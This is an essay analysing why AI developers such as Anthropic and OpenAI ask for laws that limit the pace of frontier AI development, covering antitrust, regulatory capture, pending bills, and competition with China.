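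Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree to slow development. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good for the public, and exceptions are up to Congress. A court might view a slowdown in AI differently, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

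Officials would have good reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown can be profitable even if it prevents no harm. Suppose three developers each train three models a year at a cost of $1 billion per model, mainly to avoid losing customers to one another. If they agree to train only two each, every developer saves $1 billion a year and their relative positions stay the same, but customers wait longer for better models. The German carmakers had a similar reason to agree on small AdBlue tanks.

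Each developer can lawfully slow down on its own and publish its reasons. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal in roughly this way, with labs "individually" adopting common limits. But if each company's promise depends on the others making the same one, the promises start to look like an agreement.

A mandate avoids the antitrust problem because the government imposes the restriction. Competitors may also lobby for it together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways could campaign jointly for laws that would harm trucking companies, even if the railways hoped to destroy those companies as competitors. The leading AI developers could therefore ask Congress for a 60-day wait that they might not be allowed to arrange among themselves.

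A few firms can reach a private agreement more easily than many can, but antitrust authorities have more reason to worry about an agreement that covers most of the market. This gives a concentrated industry an extra reason to want a law.

Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. A 1984 law gives joint research ventures similar protection by telling courts to weigh their benefits and by limiting the damages they may face. An exemption for agreements on the pace of development would let willing companies cooperate, but it would not bind a company that stayed out. It would also need to be narrow, or the companies could use it to save on training costs or hold back a safeguard that none of them wanted to pay for.

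### The bills and the charge of capture

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after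 18 months.

Amodei's proposal overlaps with all three on the power to block models, and with the SAFE AI Act on evaluators and pace. They seem to differ over liability. Amodei wanted developers to pay for harm when they had failed to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided by fault. A careful developer might prefer his version to the draft's. He also opposed letting companies escape liability merely by complying with a safety law, so he was not asking for the kind of protection Philip Morris had wanted.

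Anthropic's position on state laws is less clear. Its leaked October draft would have overridden many of them. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The two positions are compatible only if "most areas" has large exceptions. Anthropic may have changed its mind after criticism, or the draft may have been an offer intended to win votes, which would not necessarily reflect what the company prefers.

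The other companies have said less about binding rules. OpenAI supported government-led work in July and shared standards in November, but neither statement endorsed a particular bill. Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's September plan, which had no legal text. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it is easy to want to "pace the frontier" and much harder to defend any specific way of doing so. A company's support for the general idea is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a mandate, just as Exxon's support for a carbon tax was weak evidence that it would accept one.

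Politicians and commentators have been sceptical. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*. Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative National Review that Amodei wanted the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*).

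Critics have reason to worry about one part of the plan, because a government that can block a training run can also keep out a newcomer. Stigler considered control over entry one of the most valuable things an industry could get from the state. A new developer might have to stop work while it learned the procedures and got to know the officials, both of which an established developer would already know. Amodei wanted a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

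The waiting period looks less like regulatory capture because it applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so it restricts the leading company more than those catching up.

### Four explanations and what they predict

A company's request for a limit could come from several motives, and more than one may be at work.

| Explanation | Conduct to expect |
|---|---|
| Escape from unilateral cost | Small steps alone, an offer to do more if rivals must, and a demand for checks on everyone |
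| Raising rivals' costs | Support from companies that could comply cheaply, and clauses that burden their competitors |
| Forestalling a harsher law | Proposals milder than the bills likely to pass, with limits on state laws or liability |
| Belief in the danger | Costly action without a law, and support for rules that hurt the company itself |

The record most closely fits the explanation that AI leaders wanted to avoid the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait while asking for a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind competitors. Both proposals also included some way to check that companies kept their promises.

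Amodei wrote that competition can also improve safety through a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he wrote that this makes those companies more interested in the same practices. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Even by Amodei's account, this pressure has not been enough, since he also called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asked for a law.

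Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Investors should have objected if slowing down alone were very expensive, so they may have thought that a short delay would cost little, or hoped that a law would favour Anthropic. The shares may also have been recovering, since they had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

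Anthropic had plausible commercial reasons to want a rule that hurt its competitors. Karpf pointed out in September that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit on everyone's pace could preserve its lead, much as advertising restrictions could preserve Marlboro's.

However, under this explanation, companies with weaker positions should have objected, but Musk and Hassabis supported the September call. They might have had their own selfish reason, because a rule that slows the leader helps those behind it. The wait Amodei proposed in November would have this effect. If a 60-day wait delayed the leader by 126 days but did not delay a competitor three months behind, that competitor would arrive about a month before the leader. A company that wanted to hurt its rivals would probably choose a different rule.

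The evidence that AI leaders called for limits to forestall a strict law is mixed. Anthropic's October draft had the expected restriction on state laws, and a voluntary agreement of the kind OpenAI proposed could give lawmakers a reason to wait. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January, as Parekh notes, which probably makes a strict law more likely. Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed proposals within weeks of the elections.

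But the employees' letter and Amodei's first essay came before the elections. His November proposal also rejected a broad override of state laws and protection from lawsuits, both of which a company trying to weaken a law would normally request. If either company used its voluntary steps to argue against one of the pending bills, that would be more convincing evidence that it was trying to forestall legislation.

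Some of the industry's actions are hard to explain without real concern about the danger. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and described the competitive disadvantage of doing so. More than a thousand employees signed a request that could reduce the value of any shares they owned in their companies. Amodei said he changed his mind because models in 2023 were too weak for a slowdown to teach researchers much, whereas current models behave in ways that researchers can study.

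Critics reply that companies would do far more if they believed their own warnings. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres per hour to 85. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research to make time for negotiations with China. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

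The size of the steps companies took alone doesn't show whether their leaders called for limits because they sincerely worried about AI's risks or because slowing down alone would put them at a disadvantage. Both explanations predict nearly the same behaviour when rivals keep going, since a worried company would also take small steps alone and ask for larger ones from everyone. The second explanation usually depends partly on the first, because a company that saw no value in slowing down would have no reason to care about the disadvantage of doing it alone. The worry could still be selfish, as in the race models where a catastrophe destroys the winner's prize.

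### Is there anything like DuPont's substitute?

DuPont could accept the end of CFCs partly because it expected to sell a more expensive replacement. AI developers have no obvious equivalent, because a slower pace delays their next model without giving them a different product to sell.

The closest AI equivalent to a CFC substitute is a model with better safeguards, which would suit Anthropic's business customers. But CFC substitutes could not compete until the law restricted CFCs, whereas developers can already sell safer models to anyone who wants them. A law requiring outside testing would add to an existing advantage instead of creating a new market.

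Savings on training may be more important. If competitors also have to slow down, a developer can earn money from its current model for longer before it needs to replace it. This resembles the gain from the CFC quota more than the gain from CFC substitutes, because it comes from restricting everyone. The savings would be small under Amodei's waiting period, which lets companies keep training and releasing models, and larger under a cap that stopped them from training stronger ones.

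The calls for limits are more surprising because AI has no substitute. Producers of methyl bromide, who also lacked one, fought restrictions. But they stood to lose their product, while AI developers could keep selling theirs. An AI catastrophe could also hurt AI companies directly, whereas ozone depletion posed no special threat to pesticide makers.

### What if China does not slow down?

An American law that slows only American developers brings back some of the disadvantage it was supposed to remove, that of slowing down while competitors do not. Lifland estimates a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which is longer than the roughly three months by which the best Chinese open-weight model lags the leaders. The lag would not simply disappear, because the followers would probably slow down somewhat too. Still, a leader that accepted a short delay might oppose a long one because Chinese developers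 could catch up.

Amodei proposes to slow China by other means. He supported three bills in Congress, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and demanded that the United States keep its export controls even as he called for coordination with China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts that the advantage is large enough, because he expects safe development to require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

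Export controls make a national rule easier for American companies to accept, since they reduce the advantage that unregulated Chinese competitors would gain. They also raise those competitors' costs. Amodei's support for the controls is therefore equally consistent with concern about authoritarian states, reluctance to accept limits that rivals don't face, and a wish to hurt those rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the opposite side on China and open-source AI, according to Parekh. Nvidia would make money by selling China the chips that the controls block.

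Open-weight models have also divided the industry. In July, companies and others signed a letter defending them. Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign it and instead called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", while saying that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Limits on distillation would make it harder for followers to catch up, which would protect the leaders' income as well as their safeguards.

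A national waiting period would also be hard to apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. An agency could inspect how Anthropic or OpenAI used a new model inside the company, but it could not watch every research group that ran a copy of Kimi. Regulators could not recall such a model once it was published, so American developers of open-weight models have more reason to fear a power to block releases.

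An agreement with China would make both countries share more of the burden that one would bear by limiting development alone. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each government learn about dangers, but it would not limit either country's pace. Under a binding limit, each country would need a way to check the other's training runs, and the dispute over perplexity suggests that even choosing a measure would be hard.
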